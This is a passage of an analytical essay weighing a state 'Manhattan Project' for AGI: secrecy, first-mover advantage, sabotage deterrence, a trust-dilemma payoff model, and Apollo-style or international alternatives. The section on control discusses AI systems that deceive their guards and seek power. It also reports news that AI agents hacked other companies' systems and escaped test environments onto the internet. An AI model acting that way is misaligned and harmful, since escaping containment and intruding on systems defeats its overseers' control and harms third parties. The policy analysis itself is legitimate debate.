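A state project could keep its best model off the market, so rivals could not learn from its answers, and could impose stricter security than a company that has to attract customers and staff. *The Manhattan Trap* mentions keeping the computers off outside networks and watching employees closely. But such measures are expensive, could put off the best researchers, and would concentrate the work where a single attack could destroy it. Physicists accepted the restrictions at Los Alamos because there was a war on. Martin and Halina suspect that many people who call for a Manhattan Project for AI would be horrified if the government sent experts to a remote laboratory under military secrecy.

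Even the wartime restrictions did not stop Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall from passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. A government might reasonably hope to protect an AI model's weights for some months, which could be enough if a short lead were decisive.

### Whether being first would be decisive

According to STL.News, Clayton has said, "The risk of not being first is high." That can be true even if the winner doesn't gain the power to dictate to everyone else. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years but could not use them to dictate to the Soviet Union.

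AI Frontiers argues that AI is even less likely to give such power, because a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, whereas one AI system can be slightly or greatly better than another. This oversimplifies the nuclear case, since the seven bombs the United States had in 1946 were worth much less than a large stockpile. But the point about AI holds when both countries' models improve steadily, because the follower soon has whatever the leader had a few months earlier.

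The best reason to expect something different is that AI systems can do AI research. Suppose the leader is three months ahead when its models become good enough to make its research ten times faster. By the time the follower reaches the same level, the leader has made

3 months × 10 = 30 months

of progress at the old speed. The follower then speeds up too. If it has as much computing power, it remains three months behind by the calendar, but the difference between the two countries' systems is now far greater. An atomic bomb could not help physicists design the next one, so the American lead of the 1940s had no way of growing like this.

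Whether such a gap would be decisive depends on what the leader could do in three months. Software for attacking computer networks could be ready in that time. New aircraft or missile defences would need factories, and even DuPont, in wartime, took 19 months to get from buying land at Hanford to a working reactor.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of superiority. A country might be able to overpower others in most conflicts but still have to fear their nuclear weapons. To gain complete control, it would also have to be able to prevent nuclear retaliation, for instance by locating every submarine and mobile missile launcher or by shooting down whatever the enemy fired in return. Hendrycks and colleagues think superintelligence might make this possible because it could speed up all military research. *The Manhattan Trap* likewise says that AI would be decisive only if it arrived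 as a sudden leap and could defeat nuclear deterrents. Nobody has shown that AI could defeat them, but that doesn't rule it out, since nobody in 1938 would have predicted Hiroshima.

Rivals could sabotage a Manhattan Project for AGI before it succeeded. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a stand-off, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals deter each other with threats of sabotage, from covert interference in the training of models to attacks on data centres. They argue that this stand-off already exists because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. To keep it stable, they recommend building data centres away from cities, letting rivals see some of what happens inside, and agreeing in advance which actions would provoke which responses.

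The threat is credible for covert sabotage, which a government can deny, but less credible for missile strikes on a country with nuclear weapons. The United States decided against attacking Soviet atomic plants while it had a nuclear monopoly. It also considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, but did not do so.

A country can also sabotage a rival's programme because it is wrong about what the rival is building. In 1943 the Allies blew up the Norwegian heavy-water plant to stop Germany from building an atomic bomb, which it was not doing. The mistake did little harm because the countries were already at war. A similar mistake about an American or Chinese data centre in peacetime could start a war.

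### Whether the winner would control what it built

An atomic bomb can go off by accident, but it cannot choose a target, copy itself or deceive the people guarding it. The people who ran the Manhattan Project could therefore assume that a working bomb would do what its owners intended. The developers of an AI system that could win a war or take over scientific research could not assume the same, because the system would have to act for long periods without instructions.

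*The Manhattan Trap* explains how control of an AGI system could fail. Developers might give the system a goal that leaves out something important, or they might choose the right goal but the system might learn a slightly different one in training. Even a harmless-looking goal could lead it to seek power, since power is useful for achieving almost any goal.

Small containment failures have already happened. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* says that OpenAI and Anthropic reported their AI agents hacking into other companies' systems. Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian version of an article in the American journal, adds Google and Meta to the companies whose models got out of test environments and onto the internet without permission. The article calls the significance of these incidents ambiguous because they did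 no large-scale harm. They show that developers cannot always contain the systems they have. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence, which would be much harder to contain, though developers might also understand it better by the time they built it.

A person can control a technology without the public having any say over it. Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies to the American president, who alone can order a nuclear strike. Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic can kill millions in half an hour, but one person can decide to release a model that other people use to do great harm. Gibbons notes that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons, and that members of Congress have proposed laws to limit it. She sees similar unease about AI, and wants the government to have more time to deal with its dangers.

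A state project would change who decides without necessarily giving more people a say. The president, who already has final authority over nuclear weapons, would probably also have it over the most powerful AI system. *The Manhattan Trap* warns that whoever directed a decisive AI system would have as great an advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup easier.

The people who built the system might have little say, and Martin and Halina think this is the only way AI resembles the Manhattan Project. The Chicago scientists' warnings did not change how the government used the bomb.

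### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman turn the argument for racing against itself. They grant that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If so, they argue in *The Manhattan Trap*, a race would be extremely dangerous in three ways:

- **War.** A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack before the project was finished.
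- **Loss of control.** A system that could defeat every army would be a deadly threat if it escaped. A decisive lead would also require very fast progress, which would leave little time to make the system safe.
- **Concentrated power.** The few people who directed the system could overturn the democracy they were meant to defend.

The second danger affects the probability calculated earlier. The more likely AI is to be decisive, the less likely the winner is to be able to control it, so the two premises are not independent. Multiplying 70% by itself four times therefore probably gives too high an estimate.

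Spying creates a related dilemma. Rivals keep up with the project if they can steal its work, and have more reason to attack it if they cannot. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways out: the rival does not understand what is at stake, does not know how far the project has got, or thinks it can still win. They think the project is unlikely to keep its progress that secret. A rival that did not understand the stakes would not be racing, and one that expected to win would have to be dangerously close.

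They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if it were confident that the other would too. With the numbers they use, one state's payoffs are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

If q is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is better when

10q > 2q + 1(1 − q)

which simplifies to q > 1/9. A state would need only slightly more than an 11% chance that its rival was holding back.

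The weakest step is assigning a value of only 2 to winning a race against nobody. The value is low because *The Manhattan Trap* assumes, without argument, that states care above all about survival. A state that is already safe would then gain little from superintelligence and would take on all its dangers. But many people who want to race hope for more than survival. Aschenbrenner wrote of dominance, and the paper quotes a 2024 essay in which Amodei called for democracies to achieve "robust military superiority". If winning alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would need at least a 50% chance that its rival was holding back to justify doing the same. Above 10, it would race whatever the rival did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which Levin and Maas expect once governments believe that money can buy AGI.

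Even for a state that wants only to survive, the paper's worked example requires far more trust in the rival than its table does. In the example, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, while holding back carries a 20% risk that China builds it, with equally bad results, so the United States builds it. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China would too.

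Katzke and Futerman rely on inspection to provide that confidence. They say a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and have little connection with the rest of the economy. That might be true of a secret government laboratory, but it is not true of the companies leading the field in 2026, which sell their best models to the public and train them in the same kinds of data centre that serve their customers.

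History also gives some reason to doubt that a rival would go to war. The Soviet Union knew of the British and American work from 1941 and responded by spying. However, it was an ally for most of that time, and it had no nuclear deterrent that the first atomic bombs could cancel. The trap is a good argument against the claim that superintelligence would be decisive and that racing towards it would be safe, but it does not show that governments would agree to stop.

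### The case for a single state developer

A state project would be better defended as a way to reduce competition than as a way to speed up development. Five American companies are competing, and none can slow down for long without losing customers and investors to the others. If the government merged them, only foreign competitors would remain.

The racing model of Armstrong and colleagues shows how much this could matter. In that model the leader's safety is its lead divided by its enmity, so a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8 gave 0.25. Suppose the leading American company is that far ahead of the best Chinese one, but only 0.05 ahead of its nearest American competitor. Its safety is then only

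0.05 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 0.06

and a merger would raise it to 0.25. These leads are invented, and the model exaggerates how recklessly competitors behave. But removing the nearest competitor makes it easier to be careful in almost any version of the model.

A state project would also not need to make a profit, so it could delay a model for a year without worrying about a share price. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, repeats the observation that ending the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market, whereas stopping the AI boom might. Freedom from commercial pressure, better security, and a single organisation to hold responsible when something goes wrong together make a serious case for public control.

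The officials running a state AI project might not choose to slow down even if they could. The Manhattan Project had no domestic competitor, yet it continued at full speed after the German threat had gone. Its officials had new uses for the bomb and reputations to protect, and those running a state AI project would soon have similar motives. The present government would also be unlikely to slow down. Hindustan Times reports that Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax".

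Secrecy would also weaken accountability. Roosevelt's officials told only a few members of Congress what the project's funding was for. Companies at least answer to competitors, customers and courts, and their employees can leave and speak in public more easily than Joseph Rotblat could.

A government can also restrain companies without replacing them. In the order of June 2026, described in an introduction to Ferguson's article, the government asks some companies to let officials examine powerful models 30 days before release. Hindustan Times reports that in the White House accord that preceded the Super Intelligence Force, companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to stop their systems from hacking others. Both arrangements are voluntary. Making them compulsory would give the government much of the power to slow development that a state project is supposed to provide, without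 putting it in control of the technology. But it would not stop companies from racing one another between reviews, or protect their models' weights from foreign spies.

### Apollo and international projects

Chessen and Martell want a large public programme modelled on Apollo, the American effort to land people on the Moon. Like the Manhattan Project, Apollo cost about 0.4% of GDP a year at its peak, but it was civilian and mostly open. Chessen and Martell reject the idea that AGI is a "wonder weapon" and expect the country that uses AI most widely to benefit most. Their programme would therefore teach people to use AI, apply it to health care and education, collect data on how experts solve problems, build power stations, and fund safety research and technical approaches that companies neglect.

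They worry that a secret military project would make the public distrust AI, as many Americans came to distrust nuclear power, and would provoke China into a militarised race. China might even win that race, since it builds power stations and other infrastructure very quickly.

An Apollo programme for AGI would avoid some of the dangers of a Manhattan Project. But presenting it as peaceful science might not reassure China, because Apollo was part of a race with the Soviet Union, and Chessen and Martell still want the United States to lead the world in AGI. Much of their plan, such as training people and improving health care, would be worth doing without that aim. Martin and Halina suggest a more modest model, the electrical grid, which private companies built piecemeal and governments regulated as it grew.

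Other proposals would remove the race instead of trying to win it. *The Manhattan Trap* mentions a single international project and a worldwide moratorium on superintelligence. AI 2040, a scenario that continues AI 2027, favours an agreement between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. *FP! Week In Review #41* calls the scenario's premise absurd, but objects mainly to its economic forecast, in which American output grows by 50% in 2032 and then doubles every year on average until 2037, while employment falls to 12%. That objection is fair, but it does not settle whether the two countries could agree on a delay.

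Any such agreement would need inspections, which were the main obstacle in 1946 because they would have revealed where the Soviet plants were. Large data centres are much harder to hide, so revealing their locations would matter less. But inspectors would have to find out which models a company was training there, and both the companies and their governments have reasons to keep that secret.
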